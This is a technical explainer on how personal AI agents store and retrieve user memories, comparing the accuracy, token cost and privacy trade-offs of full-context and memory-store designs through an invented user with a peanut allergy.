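# Memory in personal AI agents: accuracy, cost and the privacy of stored preferences

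## What a personal agent stores and how it uses it

A personal AI agent is a language model that acts for one user over several steps, with tools such as search, email or files. Many keep records of past conversations and of what the user likes, needs and avoids, and look them up when a new request arrives. Engineers call these records the agent's memory, or memory store, and usually keep them outside the language model, as text in files or a database. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer some version of memory. It saves users from having to explain themselves again in every conversation. But it is also a lasting record of the user, some of it sensitive, and the agent may reveal part of it to the wrong person when handling a later request.

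Ruth, an invented user, exchanges about 3,000 tokens a day with her agent, or about 1.1 million a year. A token is the unit of text that models read and providers bill by. It is roughly three quarters of an English word, so Ruth's daily conversation is about 2,250 words. In these conversations she has said that she has a peanut allergy, which should affect every later request about food, and that she prefers trains to flights. She also once mentioned a medical diagnosis while asking for help with a letter, and she would not want the agent to include it in a message to her employer.

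### Why a language model forgets

A model acquires its general knowledge in training, which sets its parameters, the numbers inside it. Ordinary use doesn't change them. The model reads the text it receives with a request, produces an answer and "keeps nothing" (Rijo, 2026, *Agent memory*), so it is called stateless. Within a single chat, the application makes up for this by sending the earlier messages again with each new one. When Ruth opens a new chat, the application no longer sends those messages, and the model has no information about the allergy unless another program supplies it.

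The application cannot keep resending everything forever, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lists the windows of common models as of January 2024: 4,000 tokens for Llama 2, 8,000 for the original GPT-4 and 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 2's window could hold a little over a day of Ruth's conversation, and GPT-4 Turbo's about six weeks. Windows have grown since, but at her rate even a million-token window would fill up in eleven months. Longer text also requires more computation. In the standard design of these models, the computation needed to relate every token to every other grows with the square of the length, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that computation.

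Developers could instead train Ruth's facts into the model's parameters. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory for language models, rates this kind of memory weakest for auditing and deletion, because it is hard to find where in the model a given fact is stored. A person can open, correct or erase a text record, which is a large part of the case for keeping the records outside the model.

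### Embeddings and retrieval

If the records are stored outside the model, a program has to choose which ones to give the model for each request. This is called retrieval. The program can search for shared words, but a request to book dinner may share no words with a note about peanuts. Many systems therefore use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. A separate model computes them so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In Rijo's example, a search for "budget pacing" finds a note about "daily spend limits".

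Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the request "book a table for dinner" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), Ruth's allergy record (0.8, 0.6) and her train record (−0.8, 0.6). To compute cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness, the program multiplies two embeddings entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths, which are all 1 here. The allergy record scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against the request, and the train record scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The program ranks all records by score and copies the best k, called the top-k, into the context window next to the request. With k set to 1, it would copy only the allergy record.

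Han and colleagues use the word "memory" only for systems that decide what to store, when to revise it, how to settle contradictions and how to delete, so a search function alone does not qualify.

### Episodes, facts and preferences

The terms for what an agent stores come from psychology. In 1972 Endel Tulving published a chapter that separated two kinds of human memory, episodic and semantic. *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, by Renoult and Rugg, quotes his definition of episodic memory as concerning "temporally dated episodes or events" and their relations in time and space. An example is remembering a dinner in Lisbon last May. Semantic memory is organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules, such as the meaning of the word "dinner", without any record of how the person learned it. In 1987 Tulving explained that "semantic memory" came from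 an unpublished doctoral dissertation by Ross Quillian, and that he had made "episodic" out of the phrase "nonepisodic memory" in a small book by S. Munsat. He did not think the distinction was original, since philosophers had long drawn similar ones.

Agent builders use the terms more loosely. An agent's episodic memory consists of records of particular past events or conversations, with their time and circumstances, such as a record that on 4 March Ruth asked for help with a letter to an insurer and mentioned a diagnosis. Its semantic memory consists of general facts about the user, stored apart from the conversation in which they came up, such as Ruth's peanut allergy. Tulving's original semantic category centred on language, so a personal fact like this would fit it poorly, but in both cases the memory lacks a record of where the fact was learned. Han and colleagues warn that turning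 episodes into facts may erase where a fact came from, how certain it was and whether anything contradicted it. They also caution against taking the analogy with human memory too far, because a retrieved episode is an engineered record rather than a person's recollection.

Most agents mix the two, and the difficult part is turning records of events into general facts. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, gives the example of a shop's agent that handles hundreds of returns and condenses them into a rule that customers who received damaged items within seven days may have an express replacement. In Ruth's case, four railway bookings might become "prefers trains". The survey calls this step fragile and hard to validate. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) finds that the memory of current agents is still mainly semantic, and presents a system that stores both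 forms. The system writes short dated summaries of events alongside facts recorded as subject, predicate and object, with dates where the conversation supplies them. It also keeps contradictory entries, so that a later search can reconstruct what was true at a given time.

Stored preferences are a personal agent's most important records. They include anything the user likes, dislikes, needs or must avoid, from a taste in music to an allergy. The user states some preferences, and the system infers others. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a user who explains that meeting notes should have headlines and bullets, with action items at the bottom, after which ChatGPT writes them that way. *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* (Caswell, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the profile ChatGPT assembled included things the user had never typed. Inference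 saves the user effort, but it can misread why the user did something. Ruth, for example, may have taken those four trains because of a strike at the airport. A wrong guess about travel leads to an irritating suggestion, whereas a wrong record of an allergy could put her in hospital. If the store labels both simply as "preferences", the label doesn't show which one affects her safety.

### From a simulated town to a default setting

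Current designs owe much to two research projects from 2023. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, April 2023) describes a simulated small town of twenty-five characters, all run by a language model. The program recorded everything a character observed as plain sentences with time stamps, and before each action it retrieved the records that scored best for recency, importance and relevance. The researchers retrieved records rather than summarising them because summaries led to vague answers. When they asked Isabella, who runs a café, what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experience produced an answer about collaborations and cleanliness. With retrieved records, the answer mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

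The same system also turned episodes into general statements called reflections. Two or three times per simulated day, the program gave the model the 100 latest records, prompted it to generate questions about them, searched the memory for evidence and stored the resulting insights with pointers to the supporting records. When asked which acquaintance a simulated student named Klaus would choose to spend an hour with, the system without reflections picked Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour Klaus met most often, though only in passing. With reflections, it picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

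MemGPT followed in October 2023. Packer and colleagues treated the context window like a computer's main memory and an outside database like its disk, and gave the model commands to move text between them. When the window is, for example, 70% full, the program inserts a warning so the model can save what seems important. When the window is full, the program removes a batch of messages, say half the window's worth, and folds them into a running summary, while the full messages stay searchable in the database. On questions about five earlier chat sessions, GPT-4 with this system answered 92.5% correctly, against 32.1% for GPT-4 with only a summary of the sessions. The gap suggests that summaries lose much of the information needed to answer such questions. It is weaker evidence that a database is needed, because the five sessions would have fitted whole into GPT-4's window. At about a dozen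 messages each and the paper's estimate of 50 tokens a message, they come to some 3,000 tokens.

Consumer products took up the idea within months. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT with a small group of users in February 2024 and opened it to free users that September. In April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all past conversations as well as a list of saved items, at first only for paying subscribers. OpenAI now counts three generations of the feature, the latest called Dreaming V3. Memory in Anthropic's Claude went from opt-in to on by default within about a year. In October 2025 subscribers had to turn it on themselves, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reported that free users got memory in March 2026, along with a way to import their histories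 from rival chatbots. According to Anthropic's help pages, memory is now on by default for all personal plans and for each member of most organisations that signed up from the end of October 2026.

ChatGPT's memory is also on by default, according to Popular Science. Vonk (2026) compared five assistants in *Which AI assistant?* and found that Gemini's memory depends on a setting that lets Google keep a record of the user's activity. In another part of the same series, Vonk reports that this setting is on by default for adults. So a user who has never looked at these products' settings probably already has a memory store.

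### The memory cycle

A record passes through up to six steps: writing, indexing, retrieval, use, updating and deletion. At any step, information can go missing or end up where it should not.

During or after a conversation, a program selects what to store, often by having a language model extract or summarise the parts worth saving. Han and colleagues contrast eager with selective writing. Eager writing keeps nearly everything, so it reliably stores Ruth's allergy, but also her diagnosis. Selective writing reduces cost and clutter, but may miss a fact that came up once and matters a year later. Summaries can also lose important details. For example, shortening what Ruth said to "allergic to nuts" wrongly rules out almonds, which she can eat.

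Indexing adds whatever a later search will need to each record, such as an embedding, a date or the names of people and places. If Ruth says that she is travelling "tomorrow" and the record keeps only her words, nobody can tell in six months which day she meant. Shu and colleagues therefore have the model convert such expressions into calendar dates before storage. Other systems link records into a graph of people, things and events. Han and colleagues point out that a single wrong link in such a graph can cause errors in several lines of search. Indexing also duplicates some of the stored material, so once the diagnosis has an embedding and a place in a graph, there are more copies to protect.

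Retrieval can miss a relevant record. A request to order satay for six doesn't mention health, and if the allergy record is not in the top k results, the model will answer as though the allergy did not exist. Retrieval can also return too much. The diagnosis may score well against a request to book a specialist, where Ruth would want it used, and equally well against a request to tell her manager why she will be away on Thursday, where she may not.

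The model then has to use the records it receives. It may overlook a record or add to it; failed retrieval and invented embellishments were among the most common errors that Park and colleagues saw in their simulated town. When the agent uses tools, stored details can also leave the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant may use a user's location or dietary preferences to phrase a web search for a restaurant. Ruth would want such a search to account for peanuts, but it also sends a detail from her memory to a search service. An agent that writes emails can disclose more, and to people who know her.

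Stored facts need updating because they change. OpenAI gives the example of a note that the user is planning a birthday party for next Saturday, which is out of date by Sunday. But rewriting memories can also introduce errors. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with a stream of abstract puzzles, in which agents that could keep, delete or merge their records mostly kept the original episodes and did better than agents that had to merge. Puzzles differ from a person's habits, so the result may not carry over, and the paper acknowledges that an agent cannot keep accumulating raw episodes forever. Still, each time an agent merges Ruth's records, it may turn a passing remark into a permanent trait.

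Information is fully deleted only when every copy is gone. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily remove a memory saved from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If Ruth deletes only the conversation about the letter, the diagnosis may well remain stored.

### What a design gains and gives up

Designers of these systems weigh six quantities against one another. The figures for Ruth are calculated from her 3,000 tokens a day and Packer and colleagues' estimate that 50 tokens take up about 250 characters.

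| Quantity | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | Share of questions or tasks that depend on the past and that the agent gets right | Menus without peanuts, trips by train |
| Tokens per request | All the text the model reads in order to answer once | About 500 for ten records of 50 tokens; 1.1 million for a full year of history |
| Response time | Delay between request and answer, including the search | The wait while she plans a trip |
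| Writing time | Time it takes to turn conversation into searchable records | 3,000 new tokens to process every day |
| Storage | Space for text, embeddings and other indexes | About 5.5 megabytes of text a year |
| Leak rate | Share of cases in which private stored information appears where it should not | Emails to her employer that mention the diagnosis |

Accuracy figures depend heavily on how the answers are scored. Shu and colleagues gave a model the entire history for each question in LoCoMo, a widely used test that asks about long conversations. The model's answers scored 37.8 out of 100 for word overlap with the reference answers, while a second language model judged 76.7% of them correct. Both results are valid, but an overlap score from one study should not be compared with a judge's score from another.

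Indexes can take much more storage than the messages they cover. An embedding of 1,000 numbers at four bytes each takes 4 kilobytes, sixteen times as much as a 50-token message, so embedding every message would add about 88 megabytes a year. Memory can also increase the number of tokens per request, because retrieved records take up space in the context window that memory is meant to free. According to Rijo, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, loads at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index into each session. At the same ratio of bytes to tokens, that is up to 5,000 tokens before the user types anything.

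Studies define a leak in different ways, and a leak rate means little without the accuracy next to it. An agent that stores nothing has a leak rate of zero, but it could order satay because it has no record of the allergy. Raising k, the number of records retrieved, makes the allergy record more likely to reach the model when Ruth asks about dinner, but it also uses more tokens and sends the diagnosis along more often.

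## Sending the whole history or keeping a separate memory

A designer first has to decide whether to build a memory store. The alternative is the full-context approach, in which the application saves every past conversation and sends them all to the model with each new request. The application doesn't filter the history, so the model receives every detail. But this means that each time Ruth asks about dinner, the model receives her whole history, including the letter that mentions her diagnosis. The approach also stops working when the history outgrows the context window, and accuracy can fall on very long histories well before that.

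Most of the cost of a memory store comes at the start, when a model reads the history and writes down facts. This step costs more than answering one question from the full text, but each later question is cheap because the answering model reads only a few retrieved facts. Which design costs less overall depends on how many questions follow and on a discount called prompt caching.

### Prompt caching

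As a model reads a text, it computes intermediate results for every token and uses them to process later tokens. With prompt caching, the provider saves these results for the opening part of a request and reuses them when the next request opens with the same text. The model then processes only the new text, and the provider charges less for the reused tokens. According to OpenAI's caching guide, reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price on most of its recent models and a twentieth on a few, including GPT-6.2 Sol.

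The two openings must match exactly. If the application puts Ruth's history first and her question last, the model can reuse the saved results for the history when she asks her next question, even if new messages have been added at the end. If she deletes the conversation about the letter, the model has to reprocess everything after it at full price. Saved results also expire. OpenAI keeps them for at least 30 minutes by default on its recent models, and each reuse restarts that period.

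Retrieved facts benefit less from caching, since different questions usually retrieve different facts. *Total Cost of Agency* (2026), a study of what it costs to insert memories into prompts, describes them as poor candidates for caching, but it did not measure how often a cache would have worked.

### Where the costs cross

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, put the choice into two equations. For N questions about the same history, full context (LC, for "long context") and a memory store cost:

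C_LC(N) = C_first + (N − 1) × C_cached

C_Mem(N) = C_write + N × C_read

C_first is the cost of the first question, when the model reads the whole history at the normal rate, and C_cached is the cost of each later question at the discounted rate. C_write is the one-time cost of building the store, and C_read is the cost of answering one question from retrieved facts.

The values come from LongMemEval, a widely used test of memory for long chat histories. Its 500 histories average 101,601 tokens, a length that Ruth reaches in 34 days. Mem0, an open-source framework, built the memory store by condensing conversations into short, self-contained facts. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, extracted the facts, and the larger GPT-5-mini answered the questions from either the 20 best-matching facts or the full history. Building one store cost about $0.0437 and each answer from it $0.0013. With full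 context, the first answer cost $0.0265 and each later one about $0.0036.

| Questions asked | Memory store | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0450 | $0.0265 |
| 5 | $0.0502 | $0.0408 |
| 10 | $0.0568 | $0.0588 |
| 20 | $0.0700 | $0.0947 |

The memory store becomes cheaper at the tenth question and saves 26% by the twentieth. That saving is two and a half cents for one user and about $25,000 for a million such users.

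Setting the two equations equal gives the crossover:

N = (C_write − C_first + C_cached) / (C_cached − C_read)

Dividing the store's extra initial cost by what it saves on each later question gives 0.0208 / 0.0023, or slightly more than nine, so the store costs less in total from the tenth question.

The length of the history has only a modest effect on when the store becomes cheaper overall. In the study's calculations, this crossover comes at question 13 for a history of 30,000 tokens, 10 for 100,000, and 9 for both 200,000 and 500,000. The costs of writing the store, reading the history for the first time and reading it from cache all grow in proportion to its length, at about $0.43, $0.25 and $0.025 per million tokens. On a very long history the other costs hardly matter, and the crossover approaches (0.43 − 0.25 + 0.025) / 0.025, or 8.2 questions. On a short history a cached reading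 costs $0.0018, only slightly more than an answer from the store, so the store takes longer to pay for itself. The figure of ten questions therefore depends mainly on the ratios between the three prices.

### What the store lost

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit tested both designs on LongMemEval, LoCoMo and PersonaMem v2. PersonaMem v2 checks whether answers fit a user's personal details, such as habits and preferences.

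| Test | Average history (tokens) | Full context | Memory store |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 101,601 | 82.4% | 49.0% |
| LoCoMo | 15,966 | 92.9% | 57.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 22,997 | 69.8% | 62.5% |

GPT-5-mini answered the questions in both designs, and the researchers set it to reason harder when it answered from the store, so the gap most likely comes from the text it received. Extraction had reduced each LongMemEval history to an average of 2,909 tokens, about one thirty-fifth of its length. The researchers also instructed the extracting model to use only the user's messages, which excluded anything the assistant had said, such as a restaurant it had recommended. But even with the complete LongMemEval histories, GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, got only 48.2% right.

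The study identifies three kinds of detail that extraction lost:

- **Dates.** One question asked how many days had passed between a visit to MoMA and an exhibition at the Met. The retrieved memory recorded only an interest in art-themed day trips, and the model answered zero days. The correct answer was seven.
- **Implied references.** Another question asked for the user's previous occupation. The retrieved fact said that the user had managed a team of interns at a startup. With the full conversation, the model could work out that the user had been a marketing specialist there.
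- **Later updates.** A user who had gone to yoga twice a week later went three times. The store still held the old figure, and the model repeated it.

The smaller gap on PersonaMem v2 fits this pattern, because habits and preferences are the stable facts that extraction is designed to keep. For example, extraction would probably keep Ruth's peanut allergy but might lose the date of her last work trip.

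These errors change the cost comparison. Over twenty LongMemEval-style questions, full context costs about $0.0057 per correct answer and the store $0.0071, even though the store's total bill is 26% lower. At these accuracy rates, the store becomes cheaper per correct answer only after about 37 questions. *Mnemon* (2026) proposes instead adding the price of one full-context answer for every wrong answer, as if the system had to repair it. By that measure, a store that sends 1% of the text and answers 49% of questions correctly costs 0.01 + 0.51, or 52% of the full-context price. Both calculations treat all errors alike, and the second assumes that somebody notices them. A corrected answer may come too late to help Ruth if her agent leaves out her allergy when it orders dinner.

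### Mem0's own figures

Mem0's developers had reported more favourable results a year earlier. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) tested it on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini. They reported a 95th-percentile response time, which only the slowest 5% of answers exceed, of 1.44 seconds with Mem0 and 17.12 seconds with full context, a reduction of 91%. The median fell from 9.87 seconds to 0.71. Retrieved memories averaged 1,764 tokens per question, against about 26,000 for the whole conversation by their count, a saving of more than 90%.

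The difference in speed is large enough for a user to notice, but the March 2026 study has no timings for comparison. The token figure is less complete because it counts only the text the model receives when it answers, not the tokens used to build the store. In Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's experiment, extraction used about 328,000 tokens per history, more than three times the history's length. This is partly because Mem0 sends recent messages and a summary along with each new exchange, then has a model compare every extracted fact with similar ones already stored.

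Even in the developers' own test, full context was more accurate, with 72.9% of answers judged correct against 66.9% for Mem0. The later study reports different scores for a test and memory system with the same names. A later section discusses such conflicts.

### What moves the crossover

The equations assume that all questions after the first arrive while the cache is still valid. If Ruth asks one question at breakfast and another in the afternoon, the cache may expire in between. Each full-context question would then cost $0.0265, and the store would be cheaper from the second question, at a total of $0.0463 for the two against $0.0530. OpenAI now sells a cache lifetime of at least 12 hours, but saving the text for that long costs two and a half times the normal input price.

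An agent may read the history several times to answer one question. When planning a trip, it calls the model again after every search or booking step, and each call includes the text so far. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined two collections of recorded agent runs. As the context grew longer, the share of total cost spent on rereading cached text rose from 13% to 53% in one collection and from 30% to 73% in the other. If planning one trip takes ten model calls and each rereads Ruth's history, she passes the crossover with a single request.

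The study also built each store before asking any questions and never added to it, whereas Ruth adds 3,000 tokens every day. At the study's prices, extracting facts from a day's conversation costs about $0.0013. By day 34, the first full-context question of the day costs $0.0265, and the cost keeps rising. If she had asked one question a day from the start, full context would have cost about $0.48 over those 34 days, and a memory store about $0.09. The difference would be smaller if she added a lot of text but asked few questions. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the cost of writing to memory among the questions asked. With one new conversational turn written per question, one extraction system cost $0.00216 per question, compared with $0.00362 for full context.

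Prices have also changed since the study. For GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price for text it saves to the cache for 30 minutes. The study's equations don't include this surcharge. Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The smaller GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to OpenAI's September 2026 price list.

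The next table applies these prices to the study's token counts for one history: about 245,000 tokens read and 83,000 generated to build the store, and 1,046 retrieved per question. It excludes the cost of generating answers, which is similar in both designs, and assumes the cache never expires. It uses the rates for shorter prompts; the September list doubles the input price for longer prompts.

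| Model that writes the store | Model that answers | Cost of writing | First full-context question | Each later question | Store is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.07 | $0.25 | $0.010 | Question 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | $0.07 | $0.013 | $0.001 | Question 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.32 | $0.25 | $0.010 | Question 134 |

For the same history, either design can thus be cheaper, depending on which models write the memory and answer the questions. A separate memory saves money immediately when a cheap model writes it for an expensive one, but can take more than a hundred questions to do so when one model does both jobs. Comparisons between memory systems also depend on prices. In *Use and Disuse* (2026), one memory method cost less per correct answer than another only while a cached token cost less than about 15% of the price of an uncached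 one.

The last limit is that the study tested only one memory design. Others use far fewer tokens to build their stores. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports using 204,100 tokens on LoCoMo, against 1,520,800 for Mem0. Some are also much more accurate. *LeanMem* (2026) reports 91.8% on LongMemEval with GPT-4.1-mini, using about 118,000 tokens for writing. Both results come from the systems' developers, but the results do show that memory stores can score above the 49% in the March study. The next section explains how better extraction methods work.

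### Stronger models and a third option

Two comparisons from October 2026 used newer models. *MemoryTax* (Peng, 2026) tested Mem0 and full context with three models on one LoCoMo conversation with 152 questions. With GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, Mem0 scored 78% and full context 74%. With GPT-6 Luna, full context scored 92% and Mem0 80%, and with Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 95%. With all three models, building the Mem0 store cost more than answering all 152 questions with full context. The store would have paid for itself only after 372 questions with GPT-4o-mini, 545 with GPT-6 Luna and 596 with Claude Opus 5.5.

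Those numbers are far from ten, but the set-up was different. The same model wrote the store and answered from it, the conversation was short, and Mem0 supplied up to 200 facts per question instead of 20. Peng also tested whether a cheap model can extract the facts well enough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 84% using facts extracted by GPT-4o-mini and 95% using facts it had extracted itself. The cheapest arrangement in the table above may therefore lose accuracy that a better answering model cannot restore. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little.

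*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a larger scale. It tested eleven memory systems, not including Mem0, on LongMemEval. With each of two smaller models, nine of the eleven beat full context. With GPT-5.6 Luna, none beat full context's score of 84%, though two matched it. Plain retrieval, a simpler method, cuts the raw history into passages, searches them in two rounds and gives the model the best matches. It beat both full context and the memory systems with all three models, scoring 90% with GPT-5.6 Luna. But on MINT-Eval, which has more questions that require combining scattered information, it scored 34.5% with the same model, below full context's 39.7%.

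This third option keeps the original text but sends only part of it. A capable model can do the searching itself. In Peng's test, Claude Opus 5.5 working through Pi, a coding agent with tools for searching files, answered 99% of the questions correctly for $6.95. Full context with the same model scored 95% and cost $17.84. Most of the difference in accuracy came from photo captions that only the agents received. On the 88 questions that did not depend on photos, Pi scored 100% and full context scored 99%. Two other coding agents with the same model, however, cost more than full context. Weak models also searched badly, and with GPT-4o-mini, Pi scored 63%, below the 74% for full context.

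Searching the original text requires keeping it, so Ruth's letter and diagnosis would remain on file in full. But so would the dates of museum visits, and a designer who later finds a better extraction method could build a new store from the same conversations, which would not be possible if only the extracted facts had been kept.

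## Choosing what to write into memory

The designer of a memory store has to decide what each record should contain. It could be a single message, a whole session, a fact that a model has extracted, or one short page about the user that the model keeps rewriting. This choice affects what a later search can find, and determines what the agent can never recover if the original text isn't kept elsewhere.

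Suppose Ruth asks her agent on Tuesday 14 April to reword an email to her landlord. She then asks it to suggest a restaurant for Saturday, when her vegetarian sister, Nora, is visiting. The agent suggests a Thai place called Lotus. Ruth replies, "Not there, they cook in peanut oil and I'm allergic. Almonds are fine, though."

| Form | What the store would hold | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim turn | Ruth's reply, word for word | The allergy and the exception for almonds | Which restaurant "there" means |
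| Whole session | The landlord's email and the dinner conversation | Everything | Nothing, but one embedding has to represent two unrelated subjects |
| Topic-sized episode | The dinner conversation | The restaurant, the reason and the occasion | Only the email, which becomes its own episode |
| Summary | "Ruth planned a dinner with her sister and discussed dietary needs." | The gist | Peanuts, almonds, Lotus, Saturday |
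| Extracted facts | "Ruth is allergic to peanuts." "Ruth can eat almonds." "Nora is vegetarian." "Ruth and Nora have dinner on 18 April." | Statements that a search can match one by one | Why Ruth turned down Lotus |
| Rewritten profile | "You are allergic to peanuts but can eat almonds. You enjoy eating out with family." | Lasting traits | The date, the restaurant and the source of each trait |

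A more careful summary would mention the peanuts, but the model has to choose which details to include before anyone asks a question that would show which ones matter. *Back to Basics* (2026) sorts existing systems by the form of their records and finds two common failures. Some forms break up the context that gives a remark its meaning, and others bury the detail that a search needs to match in other text. *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) avoids choosing one form by storing each session in six (full text, turns, summary, keywords, events and times), which makes the records redundant.

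### How large a record should be

*EnSIMem* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared three sizes of record on part of LoCoMo, namely single turns, episodes and whole sessions. Its system divides each session into episodes by topic, keeping neighbouring turns together while they concern the same person, event or goal, and starting a new episode only after a lasting change of subject. The system answered 96.6% of the questions correctly with episodes, 94.3% with whole sessions and 90.9% with single turns. These percentages fit a subset of 88 questions, which would mean 85, 83 and 80 correct answers. A difference of two answers is too small to show that episodes beat sessions, but the evidence against single turns is somewhat better.

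The results in *MemX* (Sun, 2026), which describes a memory system that runs on the user's own machine, seem to suggest the opposite. Sun put all 19,195 sessions behind LongMemEval's 500 questions into one store, then built a second store with one record per exchange between user and assistant (100,486 records) and a third with one record per fact that a language model had extracted (220,349 records). The table shows how often at least one correct record was among the top five.

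| Type of question | Sessions | Exchanges | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | 36.5% | 39.7% | 55.8% |
| Updated knowledge | 30.8% | 44.9% | 75.6% |
| Several sessions combined | 18.0% | 15.0% | 43.6% |
| Dates and order of events | 13.5% | 13.5% | 40.6% |
| All questions | 24.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% |

Storing facts had about twice the success rate of storing whole sessions. It helped most with updated knowledge, probably because a user's mention of a change is easy to miss in a long conversation.

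The two studies need not conflict, because they measured different things. Sun tested only whether the search found a correct record, without having a model answer from it. Meng and colleagues scored the final answers, which also depend on whether the model can interpret the text it receives correctly.

Rewriting conversation as facts also does more than shorten it. In Sun's test, cutting sessions into exchanges raised the success rate by only 2.4 points, while rewriting them as facts added another 24.6. A search for Ruth's allergies could easily miss "Not there, they cook in peanut oil", whereas "Ruth is allergic to peanuts" makes sense by itself.

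EnSIMem also searches small records. For each episode, a model writes index entries that name a person or thing, its type and its properties, such as "Ruth, person, allergy: peanuts". The program searches these entries, follows their links and gives the answering model the original turns. Meng and colleagues therefore varied the size of the text the model reads, whereas Sun varied the size of the text the search matches. A system can search small records and then give the model larger ones to read.

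The wording of the index entries also affects accuracy, which was 96.6% with moderately general property names, 92.0% with names close to the speaker's words and 90.9% with very broad names such as "fact". However, the method is slow. An answer took 14.4 seconds on average, including 10.3 seconds for the model to plan which evidence it needed, compared with a published 5.7 seconds for a rival system.

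Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ContextFact*, tested the size of verbatim records more strictly. They searched LoCoMo conversations by single turns or by overlapping groups of neighbouring turns, but always gave the answering model the same number of turns. Searching by groups led to more correct answers than searching by single turns on questions that depend on a single piece of information. Groups of two found the supporting turns most often, and wider groups brought no consistent further gain.

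### Extracting facts with less loss

The Mem0 store in the previous section lost dates, implied references and later updates. Better search could not have recovered these details if they were never written down. To separate storage problems from search problems, Huang and colleagues gave a model the complete contents of seven systems' memory stores, without any search. On questions about a single piece of information, the model scored lower with each of the seven stores than with the raw conversation. Search therefore cannot be the only cause of memory systems' errors, though the test does not show whether the details were missing from the stores or only hard to understand in their new form.

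Giving the model the full raw conversation history was not ideal either. Accuracy on questions about dates or several pieces of information was 4.6 to 17.4 points higher when the model received only the complete sessions that contained the evidence. A good memory store therefore has to leave out much of the conversation while keeping the details that explain a fact.

*Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) prints the instructions for its extracting model. The model reads a fixed number of dialogue lines at a time, including some repeated from the previous batch, which it may use only to work out what the new lines refer to. From the new lines, it must write records that each make "exactly one independently retrievable claim". Under these rules, the almonds would get their own record, and Ruth's rejection of Lotus and her reason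 for it might end up in separate records.

ContextFact instead builds each record around one fact and adds its circumstances, reasons and outcome, even if these came up several turns apart. Ruth's record might read: "Ruth rejected Lotus for dinner with Nora on 18 April because it cooks in peanut oil, to which she is allergic." Before extraction, fixed rules add calendar dates next to words like "Saturday", so the model does not have to calculate them. Each record links to the turns it came from. When Huang and colleagues split their finished records into sentences or single claims and kept the amount of text per question the same, overall accuracy fell.

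The full system also gathers information about the same person or project from several sessions and checks it against the original dialogue. It scored 91.0% on LongMemEval with Qwen3.5-27B, compared with the 49% that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit measured for Mem0 using a different answering model and set-up.

In *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2026), extracted statements also helped simulated household robots work out from earlier requests which of several similar objects a user meant. The robots mostly did better with short statements about one attribute each than with raw records of those requests. But they also received notes on past searches of the house, which may explain part of the gain.

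### One profile that the model keeps rewriting

As stored facts accumulate, an agent has to search them to choose which to use. A short profile needs no search because all of it fits into every request. In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to maintain a profile of at most 2,048 tokens. They tested it on simulated conversations in which users seldom state their preferences. For example, a user might ask for help wording an email that happens to reveal where they like to eat. The model has to detect such hints while working on another task and combine them with hints from other conversations.

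The program cuts a history of up to 32,000 tokens into chunks of at most 5,000. For each chunk, the model reads the text together with the current profile and writes a new profile:

M_i = f(C_i, M_{i−1})

C_i is the current chunk, M_{i−1} is the old profile, M_i is the new one and f is the language model. After eight updates, the same model answers a question using only the final profile. The model updates the profile without access to the question, so it has to predict what information will be useful.

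The training program has the model process each history eight times, scores the final answers and strengthens the behaviour that led to the better ones. Nobody labels the profiles themselves as good or bad. All the profile updates that led to an answer share its reward. About 80% of the training questions were multiple-choice, which a program can mark reliably. The rest were open-ended, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged whether each answer suited the user.

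The trained model answered 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly from its profile. The same small model, trained to read the full history instead, scored 53.8%, and GPT-5-Chat without this training scored 45.6%. Guessing among the four options would score 25%. The profile worked about as well as the full history and was about one sixteenth as long, but both versions of the small model got almost half the questions wrong.

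The sixteenfold saving applies only to answering. The model must also read about 46,000 tokens, including the old profiles, and write up to 16,000 for eight updates.

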